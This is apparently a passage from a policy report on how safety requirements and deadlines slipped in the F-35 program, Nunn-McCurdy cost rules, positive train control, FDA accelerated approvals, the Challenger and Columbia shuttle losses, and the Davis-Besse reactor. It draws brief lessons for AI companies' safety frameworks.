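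The same selection effect makes it hard to judge voluntary safety frameworks. If companies with strict stopping rules had fewer accidents, the rules might have prevented accidents, or careful companies might have been more willing to adopt strict rules. Giné and colleagues could separate these explanations because they offered the contract at random, but nobody has randomly assigned safety frameworks to AI companies.

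A government could solve the problem of low take-up by requiring every company to accept a strong commitment, but the results from volunteers might not carry over. Halpern and colleagues' estimate of 13 points applies only to the roughly one person in seven who would have accepted a deposit. If the others had been forced to take part, they might have responded just as well, or they might have lost their money and kept smoking.

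## Slippage in weapons, rail and drug programs

Most experiments on deadlines end within weeks or months, but governments have deferred some requirements for more than a decade. Four American cases have records long and detailed enough to compare with the original promises: a fighter aircraft, a law on the cost of weapons, a safety system for trains, and follow-up trials for drugs that went on sale early. Congress changed the rules partway through the last three, which allows a rough comparison of before and after.

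### The F-35's production gate

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US military and its allies. The Department of Defense began developing it in October 2001. A weapons program normally starts with low-rate production, in which the manufacturer makes enough aircraft for testing and learns how to build them efficiently. That stage ends with the full-rate production decision. Before a program can move to full-rate production, the Pentagon's director of operational testing must report the test results to the secretary of defense and Congress.

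The department originally planned to make this decision in March 2012 but made it in March 2024. The first five dates in the table come from *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| When the department set the date | Planned decision | Delay from the first plan |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 2012 | None |
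| December 2003 | 2013 | 1 year |
| March 2007 | 2013 | 1 year |
| June 2010 | 2016 | 4 years |
| March 2012 | 2019 | 7 years |
| August 2020 | March 2021 | 9 years |
| December 2020 | No date | Unknown |
| By May 2023 | September 2023 to March 2024 | 11.5 to 12 years |

Seven of the twelve years of slippage came in three large jumps, when the department replanned the program after problems with weight, performance and cost. These jumps don't look much like erosion through small deferrals.

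The later delays came in smaller steps. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Extends F-35 Full-Rate Production Decision Due to Pandemic*, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, moved the decision from December 2019 to January 2020, then to March 2020, and then to March 2021. She had "high confidence" in the March 2021 date but withdrew it four months after setting it, without choosing another. GAO's May 2023 review, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, shows only one delay for this period, so someone who relied on its summary would miss most of the steps.

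The main obstacle was a simulator, which the department needed for 64 tests against threats it could not reproduce on a test range. An independent study in 2021 judged that the simulator could be ready by August 2022, but warned that staff might keep finding new faults. At the end of 2021, the program had 32 faults to fix before the tests, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022). Six remained in February 2023, and the program finished both the simulator and the tests that September. In 2022 an outsider would have struggled to tell whether the team was nearly finished or just repeatedly too optimistic, because the list of faults would have been getting shorter in either case.

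By one measure, the Defense Department did not relax its testing criterion for the F-35 as the schedule slipped. In March 2021, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* reported that the testing office was not considering waivers or further postponement of the tests it needed for its final report.

### Full production under another name

The gate did much less to hold back production. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) notes that manufacturing had been at or near the full rate for several years before the department made its decision.

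| Year | Aircraft delivered before the full-rate decision |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 66 |
| 2018 | 91 |
| 2019 | 134 |
| 2020 | 120 |
| 2021 | 142 |
| 2022 | 151 |

In July 2021, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021) found that the program was building nearly 25% of all planned aircraft as "low-rate" production. By May 2023 the Defense Department had delivered more than 900, over a third of the planned total. It was also planning to buy up to 152 a year at the "low-rate" stage, more than it expected to buy in some years after the full-rate production decision.

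The gate still kept the United States from signing a multi-year purchase agreement until the program passed it, although some allies were already buying the aircraft that way. In separate budget decisions, the department had earlier cut its planned purchases through 2017 from 1,591 aircraft to 365, partly to allow more time for testing. The gate did not stop the department from increasing production later.

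There was a reasonable case for continuing to build. The F-35 was replacing aging aircraft, and large orders helped bring the negotiated price of the most common version below $80 million. Stopping the production line for years to wait for a simulator would have been very expensive. But whenever a test revealed a fault, the department might have to repair hundreds of finished aircraft. By 2011 it had incurred at least $373 million in costs for such repairs, about 0.1% of the program's expected cost at the time.

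GAO was mainly worried about the cost of these repairs, so the F-35 is a weaker guide to gates that protect against catastrophe, where nobody can repair the damage afterward. But the lesson about names probably still applies. An AI company could keep a model in "preview" while millions of people used it, and never formally reach the release that its tests were supposed to precede.

A late gate can also leave overseers with little to decide. The watchdog group POGO points out in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* that the law gives Congress no explicit way to object to a full-rate decision except by controlling funding. By 2024 Congress had already paid for hundreds of aircraft.

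### Rewritten dates and unfinished jets

The F-35 program's delivery record shows how easily a new baseline can hide a delay. In September 2021, the program and its contractors revised the delivery dates for aircraft due from 2020 to 2023. Of the 120 aircraft delivered in 2020, 85 (71%) were late under the old dates and 50 (42%) under the new ones, though their actual delivery dates had not changed.

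Officials wanted the schedule to reflect the pandemic and to avoid penalizing the contractor unfairly. That may be a good reason to excuse a penalty, but the relief was temporary. Half of the aircraft were late in 2022, 91% in 2023, and all 110 in 2024, by an average of 238 days.

A major cause of the recent delays was Technology Refresh 3, a set of new hardware and software. The military at first refused to accept new jets without a working version. Lockheed Martin kept building jets and parked them at its facilities. In July 2024, facing the prospect of more than 100 parked aircraft, the program began accepting jets that could not fight, so that pilots could at least train in them.

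By May 2025 the F-35 program had accepted 174 unfinished jets, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The program withheld about $5 million for each jet, or roughly $870 million in total, and planned to release the money in stages as the contractor finished the missing work. But in June 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* reported that the newer jets still could not fly in combat.

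The refusal to accept unfinished jets worked as a gate for about a year, but it stopped deliveries without stopping production, so parked aircraft accumulated. Officials then cited the risk of storing so many expensive jets in one place as a reason to relax the rule. Slowing production as well would have greatly reduced this pressure, though the contractor and its suppliers would have lost money.

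The department also weakened the financial incentives. Under an earlier contract, Lockheed Martin could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still receive part of its on-time bonus. Under a later contract, officials realized the company would miss nearly all of that bonus, so they redirected more than $200 million of the unearned money to it for software laboratories, repairs and test equipment. A contractor that expects to receive its bonus in another form has less reason to deliver on time, although these purchases may have been sensible and helped address the cause of the delays.

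The program also relies heavily on waivers. Lockheed Martin submits a "major variance request" when it wants to deliver an aircraft that does not fully meet the contract. In March 2025, 475 of the 830 distinct requests were still open, some after 15 years. Officials told GAO that most carried a low risk and that all had closure plans, but could not provide supporting data. Their database did not record the risk, cost or closure plan for each request. The waivers leave the requirements in force, but this does little good if nobody can easily check which ones are still unmet.

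The wider upgrade program, known as Block 4, now has a later completion date and a narrower scope. In 2018 officials planned to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026. They now plan to deliver only some of those, along with some later additions, by 2031 at the earliest. They acknowledge that this does not meet the intent of the original program, but want a plan they can carry out. Finishing in 2031 would count as on time under the new plan, even though it would be at least five years later than first planned and would deliver fewer of the original capabilities.

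### Nunn-McCurdy and the original baseline

In 1982 Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Department of Defense to report when the cost per unit of a major weapon has grown too much. A large enough increase also puts the program at risk of cancellation. The current triggers are:

| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
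| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Congress added the last column, the test against the original baseline, in the defense act for the 2006 fiscal year. Before then, a program could adopt a new baseline whenever costs rose and start counting again from zero, so repeated increases could compound without a breach. The Congressional Research Service report *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that the added test prevents the department from avoiding a breach simply by resetting a program's baseline. The department may still revise a baseline, and often has good reason to, but costs are still compared with the first one.

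The F-35 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The department's estimate of the average cost per aircraft, including development, was $81 million in 2001, $113 million in 2007 and $161 million in 2012. The 2012 estimate was 42% above the 2007 baseline and nearly double the original. These figures include inflation, which the legal test removes, so they don't show the size of the official breach.

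GAO's *DOD Cost Overruns* (2011) attributes a rise in reported breaches in 2005 and 2006 to the new requirement to measure growth against the original estimate. Congress was seeing cost growth that the old rule had let the department leave out of its breach reports, and the weapons had probably not become much more expensive all at once.

Congress did not fully apply the test to the worst existing cases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that 36 programs had exceeded their original baselines. The F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone were both more than 50% over, but this did not count as a breach because of how Congress had changed the rules. The Global Hawk was still in breach because it was also more than 25% over its current baseline. The exemption may have been needed to pass the reform or to avoid a flood of reviews, but it gave the most generous treatment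 to the programs with the largest overruns.

### Breaches and cancellations

In 2009, Congress strengthened the consequence of a critical breach by requiring that the program end unless the secretary of defense certifies that it should continue. The secretary must find, among other things, that the weapon is essential to national security and that no acceptable alternative costs less. If the program continues, the department must rescind its most recent milestone approval and restructure the program before it can receive a new one.

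Breaches are fairly common. GAO (2011) counted 74 in 47 programs between 1997 and early 2011, so many programs had more than one. Congressional Research Service counted another set, partly overlapping with the first, from 2007 to 2015:

| Years | Critical breaches | Significant breaches | All breaches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 11 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 2010–2011 | 8 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 2012–2015 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 |

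The drop after 2011 could mean that the threat of cancellation made programs more careful, or only that officials set their first estimates higher, which would make a breach less likely without saving any money. Changes in the budget and in the mix of programs could also have contributed. GAO noticed that years with many breaches coincided with changes in the law or presidential administration, perhaps because new leaders are more willing to report problems they inherited.

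Cancellations are much rarer than breaches. The Army canceled its Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 after a critical breach, and the Pentagon announced the end of the VH-71 presidential helicopter in April 2009. Both decisions came before the new presumption took effect, so it can't have caused either. The department has since certified some very expensive programs, including the Sentinel nuclear missile, which it continued in July 2024 although the estimated cost had grown by 81% to about $141 billion.

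In another example, the department declared a critical breach in the F-35 program in March 2010 and certified the program in June. It rescinded the approval for development and did not approve a new baseline until March 2012, but work continued in the meantime. The breach did lead to a thorough review, more money for testing and a cut in near-term purchases.

The strength of a presumption of termination depends on who can overturn it. Here the secretary of defense decides whether to save a program that the secretary's own department chose and wants. The experiments on failing investments suggest giving this decision to someone who did not support the original choice. A new secretary may not have supported it, but will depend on advice from people who did. Canceling a program may also leave a military need unmet, so a high certification rate doesn't prove bad judgment.

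### Positive train control

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train when its crew fails to, for example when the train is about to enter a curve too fast or hit another train. Congress required it on many US rail lines in October 2008, a month after a commuter train and a freight train collided in Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Railroads had until December 31, 2015, to finish installing it.

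Most of the railroads were going to miss this deadline. They argued that Congress had required a technology that did not yet exist in the necessary form. Trains often run on other companies' tracks, so the companies' systems had to work together. The railroads also needed radio spectrum, antennas along the tracks, new equipment on their locomotives and training for their staff. Luczak writes in *100% PTC* that the effort eventually involved 41 railroads and nearly 100 organizations in total.

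In 2015 the railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some hazardous chemicals at the deadline unless Congress extended it. They said they could not operate illegally or accept the liability. Congress gave them more time on October 29, 63 days before the deadline.

This resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. In 2008 a firm deadline looked like the best policy. By 2015 enforcing it would have disrupted travel, water treatment and manufacturing across the country, so an extension looked better. A railroad that predicted this years earlier would have had less reason to hurry. It is hard to know how many did, because the technical problems were real and the companies had already spent large sums.

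According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the 2015 act moved the deadline to December 31, 2018, and set six criteria that a railroad had to meet to get up to two more years. These included having installed all the hardware, acquired the radio spectrum, trained its employees and started running trains with the system. Each railroad had to submit a new plan with yearly targets, and regulators could fine railroads that missed their targets.

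| | 2008 rule | 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Final date | End of 2015 | End of 2018, or up to the end of 2020 with an approved schedule |
| Condition for more time | None in advance; Congress changed the law | Six criteria, including finished installation |
| Targets along the way | Weaker oversight of yearly progress | Yearly targets with possible fines |
| Result | Most railroads missed it | All had finished by December 29, 2020 |

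Most railroads needed some of the extra two years. On September 30, 2020, they still had to activate the system on about 223 miles of track, or 0.4% of the total (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). On December 29, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The agency had also certified every system, and the railroads reported that their systems worked together where necessary.

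The program succeeded, but five years late. In December 2017 an Amtrak train derailed on a curve near DuPont, Washington, killing three people. The system was not yet operating there, and federal investigators concluded that it would have prevented the accident.

The second rule was better designed than the first because a railroad could get more time only by proving it had done most of the work. Congress had also written the second extension in advance, so the railroads didn't have to negotiate it just before the deadline.

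Still, the comparison can't show that the new rule caused the success. By 2015 the railroads had spent seven years developing the technology and had solved many of the hardest problems, so they might have finished around 2020 under almost any rule. They might also have taken the last deadline more seriously because they doubted that Congress would grant another extension. The 100% figure also has a baseline problem, because it covers only the miles of track still subject to the rules in 2020.

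### Drugs approved before the final evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992 it has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that probably predicts a benefit. The company then usually has to run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real. Accelerated approval deliberately defers this proof, which may be a very good tradeoff for patients who would die before a full trial ended.

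The FDA's accelerated approval program relies on companies finishing confirmatory trials after their drugs are approved. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, counted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between 5 and nearly 12 years late. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag* gives an average delay of about 20 months for the 35.

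Other researchers reported a higher rate. Of the 177 follow-up trials they examined, 100 had finished or come due by September 2021. According to HCPLive, 54 of those 100 were late. Half of the late trials had finished by then, typically about a year after their deadline.

These results are compatible because the two groups counted different things. The inspector general looked only at approvals with unfinished trials, which includes trials that aren't due yet, lowering the rate, and leaves out trials that finished late. The 35 approvals with an overdue trial were also about 13% of all 278 approvals. The 54% is the better measure of how often companies keep their promises, since it includes only trials whose deadline had arrived or that had already finished.

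A trial can be late through no fault of the company. BioPharma Dive lists changes in standard treatment and in a drug's ownership among the main causes of delay. A change in standard treatment is a much better reason for a deferral than a shortage of staff. If doctors start using a better treatment, a trial that compares the company's drug with the old treatment may become unethical or useless, and the company has to redesign it.

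But accelerated approval also makes delay more attractive. A company that can already sell its drug has less to gain from a successful trial and a lot to lose from a failed one. Patients have less reason to volunteer, since they can get the drug from a doctor without risking being placed in the comparison group. CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* reports that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may turn out to work well, so the money was not necessarily wasted, but the public paid for them for longer than planned without knowing whether they worked.

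### Moving part of the evidence before approval

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency approves the drug, and required companies to report their progress every six months, according to RAPS, a professional organization for people who work on drug regulation. Congress also made it easier for the FDA to withdraw an approval. In September 2022, Richard Pazdur and three other leaders of the agency's cancer center had argued against waiting until after approval to start a confirmatory trial.

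The change should help because the company needs the trial most before approval, when it can't yet sell the drug. Patients are also easier to recruit then. By approval, the company will already have hospitals, staff and volunteers in place. It could still slow the trial afterward, but it would find it harder to explain why a trial that had been going well suddenly stopped.

Unless someone defines "under way", a company might enroll a single patient and claim that its trial has started. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally expect the trial to have begun enrollment, to have a realistic completion date, and to show enough progress to suggest that the company would finish on time. This standard leaves room for judgment, but meeting it is much harder than promising to begin later.

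It is too early to tell whether fewer trials are late. In the study of 177 trials, the median time from approval to completion was 3.5 years. At that pace, a typical trial for a drug approved in January 2023 would have finished around mid-2026, and trials for later approvals would still be running. An early count would include too many fast trials and make the law look more successful than it is.

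The inspector general returned to accelerated approval in January 2025, after a controversy over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 despite an unfavorable vote by its advisers. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reports that the inspector general found irregularities in how the FDA had approved three drugs, but no systemic problem. The agency agreed to keep better records of its contacts with companies but rejected a recommendation to set criteria that would send more applications to its internal council on accelerated approval. The review provides evidence about how the FDA makes exceptions but doesn't show whether the 2022 law has reduced delays.

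### Comparing the four records

The table compares what the responsible organizations could do while a requirement remained unmet.

| Record | Requirement | What could continue without it | Who could allow more time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | Finish operational tests before full-rate production | Production at nearly the full rate | The Department of Defense | Met 12 years late |
| Nunn-McCurdy | Keep growth in unit cost below the triggers | The program, if the secretary certifies it | The secretary of defense | Frequent breaches, few cancellations |
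| Positive train control | Install the system by the end of 2015 | Rail service | Congress, then regulators under fixed criteria | Met 5 years late |
| Accelerated approval | Finish a confirmatory trial by an agreed date | Sales of the drug | The FDA | 54 of 100 trials late in one study |

In every case, most of the risky or expensive activity continued during the delay. The closest to a full stop was the refusal to accept unfinished F-35s, and even then the factory kept working. These records therefore show what happens to requirements when organizations can proceed without meeting them, but not how quickly the same organizations would have finished if they had been forced to wait. They may have taken longer because they could proceed anyway, or they may have been given permission because everyone knew the work would be slow.

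Of the two delays that can be measured from start to finish, the railroads' was smaller. Congress originally gave them about seven years, and they took about 12, roughly 70% longer. The F-35 program planned to reach its production decision in about 10.5 years and took about 22.5, more than twice as long. This comparison doesn't show that the railroads' conditional extension made the difference, because the programs differed in other ways. The railroads were installing a safety system on existing track, while the department was developing three versions of a new aircraft and a simulator to test them. The railroads' deadline was also set by a law that only Congress could change, whereas the department could revise its own schedule.

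Rule changes within a single program are more informative, since at least the industry and the basic task stay the same. The evidence is strongest for the original baseline. When Congress required the Pentagon to use it, reported breaches increased, and GAO attributed the increase to the new rule. The evidence that stricter consequences change behavior is weaker. Breaches became less common a few years after the 2009 presumption, and the railroads finished after the 2015 act, but other explanations are plausible in both cases. The important results of the 2022 drug law aren't in yet.

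All four records are also unusual because people noticed them. A program that slips for years attracts auditors, journalists and hearings, while one that meets its requirements on time leaves a much shorter record. We therefore can't conclude from the F-35 that safety criteria usually slip by a decade. The drug trials come closest to a base rate here because researchers counted both on-time and late trials. Companies finished 46 of the 100 trials on time, even without a strong gate.

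## Waived safety requirements before accidents

Three American cases of waived or postponed safety requirements have records detailed enough to trace each decision. Two are the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, which each killed all seven crew members. The third is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which narrowly avoided an accident in 2002.

### Challenger's seals

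Each shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, so that the second could hold if the first failed. Nobody expected hot gas to touch either ring. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He later drafted two memos warning of the danger, and investigators found no reply to them.

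| Date | Evidence available | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | Reviewers of the next flight did not discuss it |
| March 1983 | Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint opened | NASA waived its requirement for a backup |
| March 1984 | Two more primary rings had eroded | NASA accepted some erosion on future flights |
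| February 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas had passed primary rings and heated a secondary one | Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| July 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed, and the secondary ring behind it had eroded | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| August 1985 | Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a full history of the damage | They advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a fix |

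NASA approved the 1983 waiver a week before a launch. Two managers told investigators that it was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection. The waiver correctly stated that the joint had no reliable backup, yet managers kept citing the backup as a reason to fly. One of them, Glynn Lunney, testified that he had expected both seals to work most of the time.

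The argument for accepting erosion in 1984 rested on a margin of 0.005 inches. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory. The damage discovered in June 1985 was 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and blamed a leak test too weak to expose a bad ring. Marshall therefore raised the test pressure.

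However, the test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, letting hot gas reach them. When staff doubled the test pressure in one type of joint from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. It reached 88% after they raised the pressure to 200. Managers knew about this side effect but wanted to be sure that the primary ring could seal.

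Under Marshall's rules, a launch constraint was an open problem that staff had to resolve, or show would not recur, before the next flight. Mulloy had the authority to impose and waive the constraint. He testified that he checked whether new damage was "within our experience base". That experience base grew with every damaged ring, so his comparison had the same flaw as a review that compares each 4% cut with the previous version.

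In December 1985, Marshall's head of engineering wanted to clear old problems from the tracking system. Brian Russell of Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem while his colleagues were still trying to fix it. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy rejected the request, but on January 23, 1986, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. *Challenger* launched five days later with no waiver on record.

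### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to keep the joint sealed as it opened, and the company recommended not launching until the rings were at least 53°F. In bench tests, a ring took 2.4 seconds to regain contact with the metal at 75°F and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. But gas had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most opposed to launching, could not quantify the added danger.

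The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the teleconference that followed. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation against launching, but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful launches without one. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately for half an hour. One told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching.

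Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could have proved that; Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that even on the fatal flight five of the joints held.

The available data were more informative than anyone in the meeting realized. Managers had compared the temperatures of only the flights with ring damage, and saw no pattern. When investigators added the undamaged flights, they found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. Even so, the comparison couldn't show what would happen at 31°F, more than 20 degrees colder than any earlier launch. That gap would normally have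 been a reason to wait, but because the burden of proof had been reversed, it made the engineers' case inconclusive.

The officials with final authority over the launch never learned of Thiokol's objection, the constraint or the six waivers. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

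### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records for about a decade before publishing *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She first tested whether managers had committed misconduct. Her definition of misconduct required rule violations, as she explains in a passage quoted in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a blog post by the consultancy Aerossurance. She concluded that many apparent violations had followed NASA's procedures. A waiver, for example, was an official procedure with its own forms and signatures.

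Vaughan called the process she found the normalization of deviance. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the flight went ahead. That judgment then became part of the basis for the next one. By deviance she meant a departure from what the designers had expected, and the people involved usually believed they were following the rules. Information was also lost as it moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing became a one-page chart that left out the briefing's mention of cold.

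Stronger penalties might have deterred managers if they had knowingly broken rules to protect the schedule. But if they thought they were complying, penalties would have made much less difference, and NASA needed to change what its procedures let people accept. Most of the O-ring record fits Vaughan's account. Mulloy himself imposed the constraint, and engineers documented the damage in detail.

Gradual normalization explains the shuttle flights of 1985 better than it explains the decision to overrule the engineers who wanted to stop the Challenger launch. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the next level of the program, and Marshall's managers did not. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan argues that Marshall habitually demanded numbers, so the engineers lost by the group's normal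 standards. This may be right, but Lund's testimony describes a sudden shift in the burden of proof that night.

### Columbia's foam

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank to keep the supercold propellants from boiling and ice from forming. NASA's original specification allowed no debris from the critical part of the tank, because some of the shuttle's heat protection was so soft that a light press of a thumbnail could mark it. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) cites photographic evidence that foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures.

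NASA kept the specification but changed how it classified breaches of it. At first, staff treated major foam losses as "in-flight anomalies", which an assigned office had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. In 1983 a large piece came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the front attachment between the shuttle and its tank. Managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the shuttle's tiles, although nobody had fixed what caused the foam loss.

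Early in 1992 NASA launched for the first time with a foam anomaly still open. After bipod foam came off again that June, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said that foam loss was not a safety issue. Managers came to use the two descriptions almost interchangeably, although only the first admits a danger. After heavy foam loss in 1997, engineers tried fixes over nine flights. They closed the problem when the loss fell to an "acceptable level", which the board found was the level of earlier flights.

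The most alarming warning had come in 1988, when debris knocked a tile off the shuttle *Atlantis*. The exposed spot happened to be over a thick aluminum plate, and without that plate hot gas might have burned through during reentry. As in the near-miss experiments, people who had survived by luck soon stopped being alarmed.

On October 7, 2002, a piece of foam about a foot long came off the bipod ramp during mission STS-112 and damaged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an anomaly. Program managers instead assigned an "action", which required the tank office to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5, after the next mission, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. Managers then moved the deadline to after the planned return of the following mission, *Columbia*'s STS-107, which allowed two missions to fly before anyone had to explain the foam loss.

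The choice of category also affected what later reviewers discussed. Program rules required them to consider open anomalies but not open actions, and the readiness documents for *Columbia* did not mention the STS-112 foam.

At the October 31 review for STS-113, the tank office argued that foam had never caused serious damage in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance of no foam loss from the same area. Its calculation left out three known losses and treated the left and right ramps alike, though only the left had ever shed foam. The board put the true rate at about one flight in ten, which would mean a 19% chance of at least one loss over the next two flights. The board's rate relies on hindsight, because it includes *Columbia*'s own foam loss and two others that nobody had noticed at the time. Even the four losses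 NASA knew about, in roughly 70 flights with good pictures, would have given a rate near 6%.

*Columbia* launched on January 16, 2003. Foam from the same ramp struck its left wing and breached the wing's heat protection, according to an extract from the board's findings in Spaceflight Now. While the shuttle was still in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team and had attended the October review, reread the argument from that review. She wrote to a colleague, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". She was thinking mainly about whether the next shuttle could launch.

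### The space station deadline

NASA was trying to win back the confidence of the White House and Congress after the International Space Station ran late and over budget. It planned to launch a station section called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. The date was realistic when managers set it in 2001, but technical problems then used up the spare time. By the autumn of 2002, NASA needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. In December, program managers estimated that Node 2 would be one to two months late but did not change the target.

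NASA kept the Node 2 delivery date fixed but let the due date for explaining the foam loss slip. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would have threatened that delivery date and kept a station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit. *Columbia*'s last mission did not go to the station, but NASA planned to modify the orbiter immediately afterward so that it could help meet the schedule.

Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure to meet the Node 2 deadline, but many employees said there was, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed them. The board was more cautious about the effect on the foam decision, saying the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled it. Managers had been reclassifying foam losses for years before they set the deadline, so it can explain only the last of those decisions. According to another extract in Spaceflight Now, the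 board considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam itself.

### The inspection date at Davis-Besse

In 2001 an American nuclear plant found cracks in tubes that passed through the lid of its reactor vessel. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked similar plants to inspect their tubes by December 31 or justify a later date. FirstEnergy, which owned one of these plants, Davis-Besse, would have had to shut down the reactor to inspect the tubes, and wanted to wait for a refueling stop at the end of the following March. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, notes that every similar US plant had already found such cracks.

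NRC staff drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the agency's commissioners on November 21. Eight days later, the official in charge of reactor regulation agreed to let the plant run until February 16, with some extra precautions. This gave FirstEnergy 47 more days of the roughly three months it had requested.

On March 7, 2002, workers at the plant discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) traces it to boric acid in cooling water that had leaked from cracked tubes, probably for several years. The acid had eaten through the carbon steel, normally 165 mm thick, and left only a 6.35 mm stainless steel lining, according to NEI Magazine. The lining was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the reactor's core would probably have melted.

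Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, criticized the compromise in December 2002. He found that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy, and that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. NRC staff had chosen December 31 because it gave plants five months to prepare, and then struggled to explain why it was any safer than January 1. Any deadline has this problem because one more day rarely makes much difference, which is also why Akerlof's decision-maker defers.

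In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Richard Meserve (2003) rejected most of this criticism on behalf of all the commissioners. He argued that the NRC had not abandoned a firm deadline, because the August request had explicitly allowed plants to justify a later date. The NRC's experts had unanimously agreed that running the plant until February 16 raised no significant safety concern about the cracks, and the inspection confirmed their predictions about the cracks' type and size. They had not known about the corrosion, and he called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge them as if they had. He accepted that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they fully understood the extra precautions.

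Meserve was right about hindsight. The corrosion also took years, so an inspection on December 31 would probably have revealed a cavity of nearly the same size. The compromise added 47 days of exposure to a hazard that already existed.

His defense of the decision itself is weaker, because good predictions about the cracks don't show that the NRC had a sound way to decide. GAO found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even that estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted. NRC staff had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so they borrowed guidance for changing a license and did not always follow it. They took more than a year to publish their reasons.

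Signs of corrosion had also been appearing for years. In 1999 workers had to clean the plant's air coolers nine times, after several years without a cleaning. According to NEI Magazine, FirstEnergy admitted that staff had recognized such problems but not their "collective significance". An NRC inspector saw rust and boric acid on the lid during a shutdown in April 2000. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Bell (2004) noted that NRC staff later described the agency's work during that shutdown as an "institutional failure".

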